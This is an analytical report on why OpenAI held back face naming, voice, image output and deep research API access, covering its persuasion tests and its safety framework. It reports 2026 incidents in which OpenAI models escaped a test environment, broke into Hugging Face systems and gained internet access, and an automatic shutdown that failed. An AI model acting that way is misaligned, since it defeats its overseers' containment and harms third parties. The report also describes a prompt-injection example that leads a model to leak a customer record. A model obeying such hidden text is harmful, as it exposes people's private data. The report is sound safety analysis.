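How much each safeguard contributed depended on the subject. Sunburst made a safe picture for only 10.4% of sexual prompts, and the system blocked 89.1%. For political prompts, Sunburst made a safe picture 90.4% of the time, and the system blocked only 9.2%. A failure of the blocking system would therefore matter much more for sexual images than for political ones. Sunburst's worst category was violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, where 2.86% of prompts led to the user seeing an unsafe picture.

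OpenAI also tested whether people could use image generation to get dangerous information that the chat model would refuse to write. It adapted its written biology and cybersecurity tests by asking the model to put its reasoning and answer as text inside an image, then graded the answer. Neither model reached the framework's "high" level in either field. OpenAI still applied the biological safeguards it would use for a model at that level, and it can suspend accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

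Pictures now carry C2PA metadata and an invisible SynthID watermark, developed by Google DeepMind. The watermark is part of the image itself, so it is harder to remove than metadata attached to the file.

The 2026 card has no section on living artists' styles or on editing photographs of children, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has kept those two launch restrictions. It also doesn't report how often the system refuses legitimate requests, a figure OpenAI published in 2025. Without that figure, outsiders can't judge whether the system has become as precise as Jang hoped.

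## Was the deep research model kept out of the API because of persuasion?

Developers waited 29 days to get GPT-4o's image generation in the API, but almost five months for deep research. OpenAI at first seemed to link the longer wait to persuasion, the risk that people would use the model to change others' beliefs or behaviour, but then corrected itself. The evidence mostly supports the correction, although OpenAI's argument that the risk was small relied partly on ChatGPT's tight limits.

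### How OpenAI changed the wording

OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT on 2 February 2025, for Pro subscribers only. It intended the tool mainly for professional research, but *Introducing deep research* also recommended it to shoppers who wanted "hyper-personalized recommendations" on cars, appliances and furniture. OpenAI published the system card on 25 February, as it began extending access to Plus subscribers.

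According to TechCrunch, OpenAI wrote in the first version of the card that it was deploying the model only in ChatGPT, not in the API, while it reconsidered its approach to persuasion. OpenAI then said that the wording was incorrect and that its persuasion research was separate from its API plans, according to an update to the TechCrunch story. The copies of the card now on OpenAI's website have only the corrected text.

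Two days after the deep research card, OpenAI (2025) published the *OpenAI GPT-4.5 System Card*, which covers a large general-purpose model. The GPT-4.5 card is a useful comparison because its persuasion section has nearly the same paragraph about rethinking the tests.

| Version | What OpenAI wrote about its persuasion work | What it wrote there about access |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research card, original | It was reconsidering its approach | Only ChatGPT, not the API, while that work went on |
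| Deep research card, corrected | It was reconsidering its approach, stated twice | Nothing about the API |
| GPT-4.5 card, 27 February 2025 | It was reconsidering its approach, stated once | Nothing about the API |

The corrected version repeats itself, probably because of the edit. The paragraph starts with OpenAI "currently reconsidering" how to assess persuasion and ends with "We are actively working to reconsider our approach to persuasion." The last sentence adds almost nothing, and the GPT-4.5 card doesn't include it. OpenAI may have cut the half of the original sentence about the API and kept the other half.

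The corrected persuasion section has no note about the change. The web copy of the card that OpenAI now publishes is still dated 25 February 2025, but its table of risk categories omits persuasion, which OpenAI was still rating that month. The table appears to come from the later version of the company's safety framework, so the date doesn't show when OpenAI last edited the card.

### What the three persuasion tests measured

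OpenAI gave deep research a medium rating for persuasion after three tests.

ChangeMyView uses posts from a Reddit forum of that name, where people explain an opinion (in OpenAI's example, that guests should take their shoes off by default) and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI had its models write replies to such posts and collected persuasive replies that people had already written. Human raters scored each reply from 1 to 5. After 3,000 ratings, all the models, including deep research, scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles of human replies, so a random reply from a model had roughly an 80% to 90% chance of scoring higher than a random human one.

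On Reddit, the person who wrote the post awards a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. OpenAI's human raters hadn't written the posts. They judged how persuasive an argument looked, so the test doesn't show that anybody changed their mind.

In MakeMePay, the model being tested plays a con artist, and GPT-4o plays a person who has just received $100. The con artist tries to get some of the money, which GPT-4o has been instructed to be rational about. Deep research got a payment in 36% of 1,000 conversations.

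MakeMeSay is a word game. The model being tested gets a secret codeword, such as "crate", and tries to make GPT-4o say it first. GPT-4o isn't told about the game until the end, when it gets a chance to guess the word. If it guesses correctly, the tested model loses. Deep research won 24% of these games, fewer than GPT-4o won in the same role and far fewer than o3-mini, which won 62%.

GPT-4.5 did better than deep research on two of the three measures that OpenAI reported for the simulated games:

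| Measure | Deep research | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MakeMePay: conversations that led to a payment | 36% | 57% |
| MakeMePay: share of all the available money obtained | 21% | Below 21% |
| MakeMeSay: games won | 24% | 72% |

The two MakeMePay measures differ because GPT-4.5 learned to ask for small amounts, such as "just $2 or $3". If both of deep research's figures come from the same conversations, it collected $21,000 of a possible $100,000 in 360 payments, or about $58 per payment. GPT-4.5 averaged less than $37. A fraudster might prefer either approach, since many small payments can attract less suspicion than fewer large ones.

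None of these results makes deep research look unusually persuasive. It wrote good arguments, but so did every other model in the ChangeMyView test, and it did poorly at the word game.

### Why a simulated victim is weak evidence

All 1,000 conversations had the same target, GPT-4o, so they provide little evidence of how results would vary among a thousand different people. By the usual formula, the margin of error on 36% is about three percentage points either way, but that margin measures only how consistently deep research can get money out of GPT-4o.

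GPT-4o also differs from a human victim in ways that could make the model being tested look more or less dangerous than it is. GPT-4o may be easier to persuade because it is trained to be helpful and keep a conversation going, while a person can ignore a stranger's message asking for money. It also loses nothing by giving away simulated money, and it can't check the story with a relative. But it may be harder to manipulate in other ways because it doesn't get lonely or frightened, and real fraudsters exploit both feelings.

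OpenAI also ran both games without web browsing, because the conversations didn't require outside information. This removed the ability that most distinguishes deep research from other models. A con artist with a search tool could look up the victim's employer, hobbies and relatives before writing the first message. OpenAI warned that its results were likely to be lower bounds, since better prompting or additional tools could bring out more ability.

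OpenAI reported only the launched deep research model's results for these tests because that model "does not refuse on this task". The company had trained its reasoning models to refuse some political persuasion, but deep research would still play a con artist targeting a simulated victim when asked.

The tests, including the codeword game, also don't measure persuasion by omission, to which deep research may be particularly well suited. Its reports come with citations, and Willison pointed out on the day the card came out that checking them will catch most invented facts but won't reveal what the tool has left out. A report can mislead a careful reader with accurate facts if it omits the ones on the other side.

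OpenAI recognised part of the problem, writing that real persuasion risks depend not only on the ability to write persuasively but also on whether someone can tailor the content, distribute it widely and keep presenting it over time. It had found that real influence operations often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence. The two games and the forum test measure none of this, and OpenAI was already planning to rethink the tests behind the medium rating.

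### Experiments on real people

OpenAI knew how to test persuasion on real people because it had done so for GPT-4o the year before. It compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers, and measured participants' opinions on political topics. Overall, GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the writers, though it did better in three of twelve comparisons. Those results were just enough to give it a medium rating for persuasion under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance.

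OpenAI measured how far spoken conversations with GPT-4o shifted people's preferences between hypothetical political parties. They had 65% of the effect of conversations with another person. A week later, the effect of the AI conversations was only 0.8%. The follow-up matters because a campaign gains little from changing an opinion briefly. OpenAI reported no comparable experiment for deep research.

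A 2025 experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West, which involved 900 people and compared GPT-4 with human persuaders, offers better evidence about conversation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that when GPT-4 had personal information about the participant, it had a 64.4% success rate and 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human without that information.

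These two numbers appear to express the same result. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

- Odds for GPT-4: 64.4 ÷ 35.6 ≈ 1.81.
- Even odds, if neither side had an advantage: 50 ÷ 50 = 1.
- Difference: about 81%.

The 64.4% therefore seems to be how often GPT-4 did better than a human persuader, not the share of people who changed their minds. It's still a substantial advantage. Personal information also helped in four studies by Matz and colleagues (2024), with 1,788 participants in total. On subjects such as exercise and donations to charity, messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's preferences influenced them more than general messages did.

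None of these researchers tested deep research, but they found that tailoring a message to a real person had an effect, which OpenAI's three tests didn't measure. This makes OpenAI's decision to reconsider its tests look sensible. A model that can research people online might be good at tailoring messages to them even if it is bad at getting GPT-4o to say a particular word, such as "crate".

### What developers got in June 2025

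In late June 2025 OpenAI released two deep research models through the API, one built on o3 and a cheaper one built on o4-mini. Users in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Does OpenAI API support the Deep Research model?*, had noticed that ChatGPT began using the lighter version on 24 April. ChatGPT switched to it when subscribers had used up their queries on the full version.

OpenAI charged developers by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. The larger model cost $10 per million tokens it read and $40 per million it wrote, according to OpenAI's *o3-deep-research*. The smaller one cost $2 and $8, according to OpenAI's *o4-mini-deep-research*. Web searches cost another $10 per thousand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*.

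In practice a report was cheap. In *Exploring OpenAI's deep research API model o4-mini-deep-research*, Willison (2025) asked the smaller model that October to find surviving orchestrions, large mechanical instruments that imitate an orchestra. The search cost him $1.10 and found 19, although he had checked only one of them.

The API version also differed from the one in ChatGPT, where a second model asked the user follow-up questions and rewrote the request before the research began. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*, the API left out both steps, so developers had to write complete instructions themselves. They could connect the model to their own files, or to services such as Dropbox and Gmail, and could limit how many searches it made. A request could take tens of minutes, so OpenAI recommended running it in the background and having the system notify the developer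 when it finished.

The guide has a long section on safety risks, but it's about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read. In OpenAI's example, a company uses deep research to look up potential customers. One web page contains invisible text with an instruction to put a customer's private record into the model's next search. If the model follows this instruction, the attacker gets the record.

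OpenAI had tested such attacks before publishing the system card. Without the launch safety training, between 1.5% and 4% of text attacks succeeded, depending on the type, as did between 5% and 19% of attacks that included images. With the training, the published rates work out to one success in 985 text attacks and one in 181 image attacks. OpenAI expected real attackers to use more sophisticated attacks than the ones it had tested.

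Prompt injection is a clearer safety reason for caution with the API than persuasion is. A developer who connects a customer database gives an attacker much more to steal, and the damage could affect people who have never used deep research. But OpenAI didn't cite prompt injection as a reason for the delay.

The guide doesn't mention persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from its Preparedness Framework in April. The company therefore never publicly announced that it had finished reconsidering its approach and could open the API.

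### Would a slow, expensive model suit a propaganda campaign?

OpenAI argued that deep research posed a limited persuasion risk, mainly because someone running a mass campaign would probably choose a cheaper, faster and less wordy model. It described deep research as a "high-compute, high-latency model with low rate limits", meaning that users can make only a few requests, and each one uses a lot of computing power and takes a long time.

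Some of this is true of the model no matter how OpenAI sells it. Deep research reads many web pages before it writes, which takes time and computing power. It also writes long reports, and few people will read several pages about a local election from a stranger.

OpenAI set the low rate limits separately for each subscription plan, not because of anything about the model, and could change them at any time. An argument that the model was safe because people couldn't use it much would weaken once OpenAI raised the limits.

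Slowness would also matter less in the API, because a program can start many requests at once and collect the results later. Someone preparing articles for next week could easily wait 20 minutes for each one, though that delay would ruin a conversation. A program running 100 requests at a time, each taking 20 minutes, would finish 10,000 reports in about 33 hours, if OpenAI's limits for the account allowed it.

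The cost of 10,000 reports would be:

- Through ChatGPT Pro, at 120 a month: 84 accounts, costing 84 × $200 = $16,800 for one month.
- Through the API, if each cost what Willison paid for the smaller model: 10,000 × $1.10 = $11,000.
- Through the API with the larger model, at up to five times that price: $55,000.

The API is therefore not dramatically cheaper, and for the larger model it could cost more. But it lets one customer automate the work. Someone using ChatGPT would have to manage 84 accounts and submit 10,000 requests by hand, and OpenAI might notice and ban the accounts. Large-scale use is routine on the API, so a suspicious customer is harder to tell from a market research company.

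A campaign may not need 10,000 reports. A propagandist could have deep research write one thorough report on, say, a proposed wind farm, and then use a cheaper model to turn it into thousands of short messages. The cost and speed of deep research would then hardly limit the campaign, and neither would the API restriction, because an ordinary ChatGPT subscription would provide the one report.

API access would be most useful to a campaign that researched each person separately. In *We're in Deep Research* (February 2025), Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a compute cost of around 50 cents is trivial for someone who will read the report, but not for someone generating reports continuously at scale. That supports OpenAI's view for campaigns aimed at millions of voters. It is less reassuring for one aimed at the few hundred people on a pension fund's board or in a state legislature, because even $5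 a person would be very little.

OpenAI had some safeguards against this. It trained deep research to refuse requests for private information about people. The launched model followed the rules on 96% of 55 test prompts written by hand, compared with 69% for a version without the safeguards. But legislators are public figures, and a lobbyist could learn a lot from their speeches and voting records without asking for anything private. An API customer could also supply its own files on the people it wanted to persuade.

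The refusals on political persuasion may not have stopped a determined customer either. When OpenAI tested deep research on the hardest prompts from its earlier testing of o3-mini, the model avoided unsafe answers only half the time. The GPT-4.5 card describes a similar set of prompts made for o3-mini, which covered political persuasion, extremism and other subjects. OpenAI didn't publish a separate score for persuasion.

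OpenAI's argument is strongest as a comparison with what was already available. Other OpenAI models wrote arguments that scored about as well on ChangeMyView, and GPT-4o was already in the API. A propagandist who could use a faster model would gain little from deep research except its ability to find facts. It is therefore reasonable to expect that API access would add little risk, even without rate limits.

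### A drafting error or a withdrawn reason?

OpenAI says the original wording was wrong, and its treatment of other models supports this. GPT-4o had the same medium rating for persuasion, and OpenAI still sold it through the API. GPT-4.5 also got a medium rating and did much better in the simulated games, except at maximising the money it obtained, yet OpenAI put no restriction on API access in the persuasion section of the model's card. If persuasion had been enough to keep deep research out of the API, it's hard to see why OpenAI treated these models differently.

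There were also practical reasons for a delay. Developers needed a way to run requests that took tens of minutes, and OpenAI released its notification system for finished tasks at the same time as the deep research models. A shortage of computing power is also plausible, because OpenAI limited how much even people who paid $200 a month could use the tool. OpenAI didn't give either as its reason.

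A more suspicious reading is that persuasion was a reason and OpenAI withdrew that explanation after the press noticed it. The original sentence was specific about both the API and the research on persuasion, so it would be odd to write by accident. It also fitted the surrounding argument. If low rate limits helped make deep research unsuitable for mass persuasion, keeping it in ChatGPT, where those limits applied, was a sensible precaution while OpenAI improved its tests.

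OpenAI also had a motive to remove the sentence. Readers could have taken it as a promise to finish the persuasion work before opening the API, and developers would have wanted to know when that would be. Removing it left OpenAI free to release the models whenever they were ready, which it did four months later without announcing any results from the persuasion work. But OpenAI would have had the same motive if the sentence had simply been a mistake, so the motive is weak evidence that the sentence was true.

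The original sentence may also not have been meant to explain the delay. "While" can mean only that two things are happening at the same time. Someone writing about persuasion could have mentioned the lack of API access because it reduced the risk for the moment, even if others at OpenAI had delayed access for different reasons. That would make TechCrunch's reading natural and OpenAI's correction accurate.

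This last explanation fits the evidence best because it accounts for the specific wording, the argument about rate limits, and OpenAI's willingness to sell other models with the same rating. It is still a guess about how a few people wrote one sentence. OpenAI could have settled the question by explaining why developers had to wait, but the corrected section no longer mentions the API.

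## Did OpenAI's safety framework require any of these decisions?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not require it to hold back any of the four features. OpenAI had stopped GPT-4 from naming people before the framework existed, and it later rated GPT-4o and deep research at levels that allowed their release. The framework was meant for catastrophes such as a biological attack, while most of the dangers OpenAI saw in faces, voices and pictures were smaller and more personal.

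### What the 2023 rule allowed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or severely harm many people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The four categories it tracks are cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy.

OpenAI planned to rate each model in every category both without and with its safeguards. For the rating without safeguards, it would test the most dangerous version its staff could produce, for example after extra training in a particular kind of misuse. The rating with safeguards decided what OpenAI could do next. For persuasion, the levels worked like this:

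| Rating with safeguards | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Deploy it and develop it further |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a talk with a randomly chosen person | Deploy it and develop it further |
| High | Like someone who can change opinion across a whole country | Develop it further, but not deploy it |
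| Critical | Able to get almost anyone to act against their own interest | Neither |

Two models rated medium could differ a lot, because the band runs from the persuasiveness of an average opinion piece to just below that of a person who can sway a whole country. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and expected to refine them.

This rule could have forced OpenAI to hold back a feature. For example, if a model had been rated high only because of its voice, OpenAI could have switched the voice off to lower the rating to medium. It could also have offered the voice only to trusted customers, which the framework lists as a possible safeguard.

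### Who made the decision

The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and recommended what to do, but it couldn't block a release. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive had chosen, made the decision and could do so without the group's participation. The framework explicitly denied the group the power to "filibuster". The board of directors could reverse a decision.

Leadership also appointed the group's members and chair, in consultation with the board. The group was supposed to recommend the most targeted safeguards possible and to treat pausing deployment or development as a last resort.

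These arrangements set a minimum level of caution. An executive could still be more careful than the ratings required, as Mira Murati reportedly was when she delayed the voice mode.

### The ratings in the four cases

| Held-back feature | Framework rating | Did the rule prevent release? |
|---|---|---|
| Naming people in photographs | None, because the framework didn't exist yet | No |
| Real-time speech | Low for persuasion; GPT-4o as a whole was medium | No |
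| Native image output | No separate rating; GPT-4o as a whole was medium | No |
| Developer access to deep research | Medium in all four categories | No |

OpenAI released GPT-4 with vision to subscribers about twelve weeks before it published the framework. It kept the block on naming people from their faces after the framework came out, but none of the framework's four categories covers facial recognition.

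GPT-4o was far from a high rating in most categories. OpenAI gave it 172 hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. It solved 19% of the high-school-level challenges, none at university level and 1% at professional level. In 100 trials, it never completed the tasks that tested whether a model could copy itself and keep itself running. Persuasion was the only category in which it reached medium, by a narrow margin.

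GPT-4o's medium rating came from its text, which OpenAI released on the first day, while the speech it held back was rated low. If the framework had determined the order of release, OpenAI would have had more reason to delay the text than the speech.

The low rating for speech is based on limited testing, because persuasion was the only category OpenAI tested in audio as well as text. But the company concluded that the voice feature didn't meaningfully add to any of the risks it tracked. The framework may have delayed the feature somewhat, since OpenAI had to finish its tests before deployment and one of them included a follow-up a week later, but that doesn't explain a delay of months.

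OpenAI's published ratings for GPT-4o don't cover the images the model generates, even though a convincing fake photograph can change people's minds. The company added no rating when it released image output.

The rule is clearest for deep research, because OpenAI published it with the model's medium ratings. OpenAI had also restated the rule on 7 February 2025, five days after deep research launched in ChatGPT. The framework defines deployment as any way of releasing a technology for outside use, so the same limit applied to ChatGPT and the API.

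Releasing the model through the API, without ChatGPT's tight usage limits, probably would not have raised its persuasion rating. The rating definitions depend on how persuasive a model's content is, not on how much of it a customer can produce.

### The persuasion study behind GPT-4o's ratings

To rate GPT-4o's voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where three election forecasters all expected a safe Senate race. It didn't explain its choice of states, but it presumably wanted to avoid influencing a close election. Participants either listened to a recorded clip or had a conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. OpenAI then measured how far participants' preferences between hypothetical political parties had shifted.

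| What participants heard | Effect straight away | Effect a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Conversation with a person | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| Clip voiced by GPT-4o | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Clip voiced by a person | 7.82% | 1.19% |

OpenAI's comparison with humans comes from the middle column:

- Conversations: 5.74 ÷ 8.85 ≈ 65% of the human effect.
- Clips: 6.08 ÷ 7.82 ≈ 78% of the human effect.

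The negative figure means that people who had heard GPT-4o's clips had moved slightly the other way a week later, but an effect that small could easily be chance.

After a week, conversations with a person had kept about a fifth of their original effect, and conversations with GPT-4o about a seventh. This is better evidence that one political conversation rarely has a lasting effect than that GPT-4o is especially bad at persuasion. After the follow-up survey, OpenAI played participants clips supporting the opposing view, to limit any influence the study had on them.

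A medium rating required the model to be about as persuasive as ordinary human content, and its voice output fell short of that. Its text did slightly better when compared with articles by professional writers.

OpenAI used different questions to test GPT-4o's persuasiveness in text and speech, and compared each with a different kind of human persuasion, so the two ratings don't show that the model was less persuasive aloud than in writing. A spoken argument could have persuaded people more than a written one and still received a lower rating, because the human speakers were harder to match in persuasiveness than the writers.

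The study also left out the imitation of real people, the use of voice that OpenAI worried about most. Nothing in its description suggests that participants heard GPT-4o imitate a politician or a relative. A cloned voice may persuade people because they trust the person being imitated, even if the argument is poor.

### Risks the framework mostly left out

A stalker who learns a stranger's name can ruin that person's life, but that harm is far below the framework's definition of a catastrophe. So is the harm from a fake sexual image or a phone fraud against one company. OpenAI's GPT-4o system card therefore covers voice cloning and speaker identification in a different section from the framework tests.

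The framework overlapped slightly with concerns about voice cloning, because OpenAI counted deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or information) as part of persuasion. OpenAI described a model at the medium level as one that would significantly aid typical scams, but the framework still allowed the company to deploy it.

OpenAI could have added a category for identifying faces or making fake images, since the framework commits it to looking for new kinds of catastrophic risk. The thresholds might have depended on harm to very large numbers of people. For example, a government could use a chatbot that identifies any stranger against protesters everywhere. OpenAI added no such category before releasing the features it had held back.

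OpenAI may still have had safety reasons for these decisions. It presented the framework as one part of its approach, added to existing measures such as red teaming and refusals. Those measures, and probably the law, better explain the block on naming faces. But because OpenAI chose these restrictions itself, it could lift them without meeting any published threshold. In March 2025, for instance, it was free to let users make pictures of politicians without first showing that a risk rating had fallen.

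### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, has three tracked categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to undo.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria. It planned to deal with the risk in other ways:

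- through the Model Spec
- by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying
- by investigating misuse, including covert influence operations

OpenAI also argued that much of the problem needed society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on C2PA labels and its support for state laws on labelling AI content.

OpenAI didn't explain which criteria persuasion failed. The most likely one is severity, because the new version of the framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A stolen election might not directly cause either. Yet in 2023 OpenAI had written that a highly persuasive model could "dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes", and that one rated critical could help someone control nation states. OpenAI seems to have narrowed the kinds of harm the framework covers,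 rather than decided that persuasion was harmless.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported mixed reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, thought it was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states.

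An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously thought it was reasonable to rely on terms of service, and said that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. OpenAI's tests on deep research support the point about testing, since they mostly measured whether one model could trick another. That makes it easier to defend dropping those tests than dropping the commitment to test for persuasion. Terms of service also work only if customers obey them or OpenAI catches those who don't.

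The revision also removed the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in OpenAI's work. This is consistent with the release of GPT-4o, whose borderline medium rating had no visible effect on the decision.

Under its 2023 rule, OpenAI could release a model that rated high without safeguards if the safeguards brought the rating down to medium. Since 2025, it has rated the ability itself, and the Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards, after previously ruling out anything above medium, but the change is smaller than that suggests. Still, it replaced a simple published limit with a judgement that outsiders can't easily check.

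Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad that the company had updated its safety framework but complained that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning those it has trained further. The updated framework does require a new review when a significant new feature makes the existing assessment out of date, but only for the categories it tracks. Persuasion was no longer one of those categories when OpenAI opened deep research to developers that June.

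OpenAI has since returned to part of this subject because of European law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets legal requirements, covers what the European Union calls systemic risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes harmful manipulation among these risks.

### What if a rival releases something dangerous?

The 2025 framework lets OpenAI change its own requirements if another company releases a model with high or critical abilities in a tracked category and doesn't protect it comparably well. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its safeguards in that category only if:

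- it judges that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly admits the change
- it keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim

OpenAI reasons that its safeguards protect the public less once a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere. If anyone could get help with a cyberattack from a rival's chatbot, refusing the same help in ChatGPT would stop few attackers.

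Critics thought the framework encouraged companies to compete by cutting safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the company's decisions depended on competitive pressure, not safety. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the "race to the bottom is speeding up".

The conditions make the clause narrower than these comments suggest, but the main problem is still that OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Staying slightly ahead of a careless rival is also a weak standard, because two companies could take turns lowering their safeguards, each claiming to respond to the other.

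The clause about relaxing safeguards for high or critical abilities could not have affected the four features. OpenAI blocked face naming and released GPT-4o's voice and images before it wrote the clause. Deep research reached developers afterwards, but the clause did not apply because OpenAI had rated the model medium.

### Decisions tied to risk in 2026

By December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a high risk, according to *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg report (Coulton, 2025). The framework began to matter much more in 2026.

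On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of such a model until it had specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra the same month, so the critical rating led to stronger protection but did not permanently bar release.

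Other decisions that year followed incidents. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), it also adopted a rule that staff must immediately pause a training run or test if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

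From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools after a research model gained limited internet access during training, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI would resume only after checking its repairs and testing the new defences with its own attacks. It would not train the model involved any further.

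OpenAI's written rule also failed in this episode. A person acknowledged the alert within minutes, but the automatic shutdown didn't work and the run continued for about two and a half hours, past the 30-minute limit OpenAI had set in August.

This pause had a known cause, a defined scope and conditions for ending it. OpenAI published nothing as specific about the four features it held back. Its 2024 plan for voice cloning, which set conditions for a wide release, came closest.

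A less clear case was GPT-6.1 Astra, another model, which OpenAI delayed on 28 September 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the danger of unauthorised actions. This explanation was more informative than the 2024 statement about the voice mode, but neither defined the bar.

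OpenAI also restricts access to some tools as part of its protection against serious misuse. It offers its strongest cyber-defence tools, called Daybreak, and its biology model, Rosalind, only to specialists it has vetted. These are the closest recent equivalents to a held-back feature, but here the danger falls into one of the safety framework's tracked categories.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a frontier model's safety before continuing reinforcement learning, a major type of training. The paper said OpenAI was still working towards full safety cases, like those used for aircraft.

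OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's use into three stages. Researchers first use the model in isolation, then employees use it in their ordinary work, and finally OpenAI releases it to the public. OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or cancel the release.

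The second stage is much riskier than the first because the model can access the internet and OpenAI's source code and employee messages. Before release, OpenAI runs further safety tests, and for its most capable models it brings in outside testers.

These stages depend on who can use a model, not on which features are switched on. If OpenAI had used the same system in 2024, it would have reviewed GPT-4o before the public launch in May. Turning on voice or images later would not have moved the model to a new stage, so OpenAI would have needed another reason to review them.

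## Did competition decide when the features came out?

OpenAI's safety framework left the company free to choose when to release the four features. Competition with Google probably influenced the date of GPT-4o's launch, 13 May 2024. But that day OpenAI released only text and image input, and demonstrated speech without releasing it. There is much weaker evidence that rivals determined when OpenAI released the features it had held back.

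### What each explanation predicts

If safety work determined when OpenAI released each feature, the release dates should fall soon after it finished a test or added a new control, whatever its rivals were doing, and should be later when that work ran late. If competition determined the timing, the dates should fall just after a rival's launch, or just before one OpenAI expected, even when safety work was unfinished.

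The most useful evidence comes from cases where a rival is about to launch and OpenAI hasn't finished its tests, because OpenAI must then choose between releasing the feature and finishing the tests first. If the tests finish in the week of a rival's launch, the release date can't show whether competition or testing decided the timing.

Ordinary engineering is a further possibility. A company may release a feature when it finally works and there are enough servers to run it.

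Google was the rival in most reports about OpenAI's timing, with its Bard chatbot and then with a family of models called Gemini.

| Feature | Google's launch | OpenAI's release | State of OpenAI's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image input, with face naming blocked | Gemini, December 2023 | 25 September 2023 | New refusals, which OpenAI called imperfect |
| Real-time speech | Gemini Live, 13 August 2024 | Small test on 30 July 2024, most paying subscribers in late September | Outside testing finished in June, some remedies still in development |
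| Native image output | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 12 March 2025, for developers | 25 March 2025 in ChatGPT, 23 April for developers | Test results published on the day of release |
| Deep research for developers | No launch linked to OpenAI's date | Late June 2025 | No announced result from the persuasion work |

### Image input and the race with Gemini

In September 2023, The Information reported that OpenAI was racing to release GPT-4's image features before Google launched Gemini, which would also work with pictures, citing one person with knowledge of the situation. Google had already shared Gemini with a small group of outside companies. OpenAI began releasing the image features later that month. Google launched Gemini in December but had not yet released its most powerful version, according to Fortune (2023).

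That sequence is consistent with a race between OpenAI and Google. The Decoder's *OpenAI could answer Google's Gemini with GPT-Vision and "Gobi"* argued that an autumn launch would be well timed to counter Google, and suggested OpenAI's developer conference on 6 November as a possible date. The Decoder was only guessing at OpenAI's plans, and OpenAI began the launch six weeks before the conference.

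The Information's report also offers some support for the safeguards explanation. According to a summary in Wallstreetcn's *AI Sets off a New Wave?* (2023), OpenAI had waited mainly because it feared misuse, such as solving CAPTCHAs or tracking people by their faces, and its engineers now seemed close to resolving the legal concerns. OpenAI also added a new control before the launch by training the model to refuse to name people.

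Google began adding image features to some versions of Bard in May, according to Scientific American's *The Latest AI Chatbots Can Handle Text, Images and Sound. Here’s How*, and Techopedia counted image input among Bard's main advantages over OpenAI's products that summer. If OpenAI had simply been matching its rivals, it would have had good reason to release its own image input months earlier.

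Competition may have set the deadline while safeguards determined what OpenAI left out. A broad refusal to name anyone let OpenAI launch without first deciding whether the model should recognise Alan Turing, or whether celebrities could opt out. More precise rules would have taken longer to write and test. OpenAI also faced little competitive pressure to lift the block afterwards, at least from Bard, which rejected pictures of faces altogether when researchers tried it.

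### The rush to launch GPT-4o

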